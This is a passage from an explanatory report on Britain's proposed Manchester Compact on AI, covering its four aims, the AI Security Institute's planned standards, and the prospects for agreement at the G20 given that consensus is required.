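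Britain announced its own plan on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for the Manchester Compact: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, but has not offered them a share in any model or data centre.

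Britain hopes to agree the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Paris Call, both belong to the G20, so they could take part in the negotiations. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement or insist on weaker terms.
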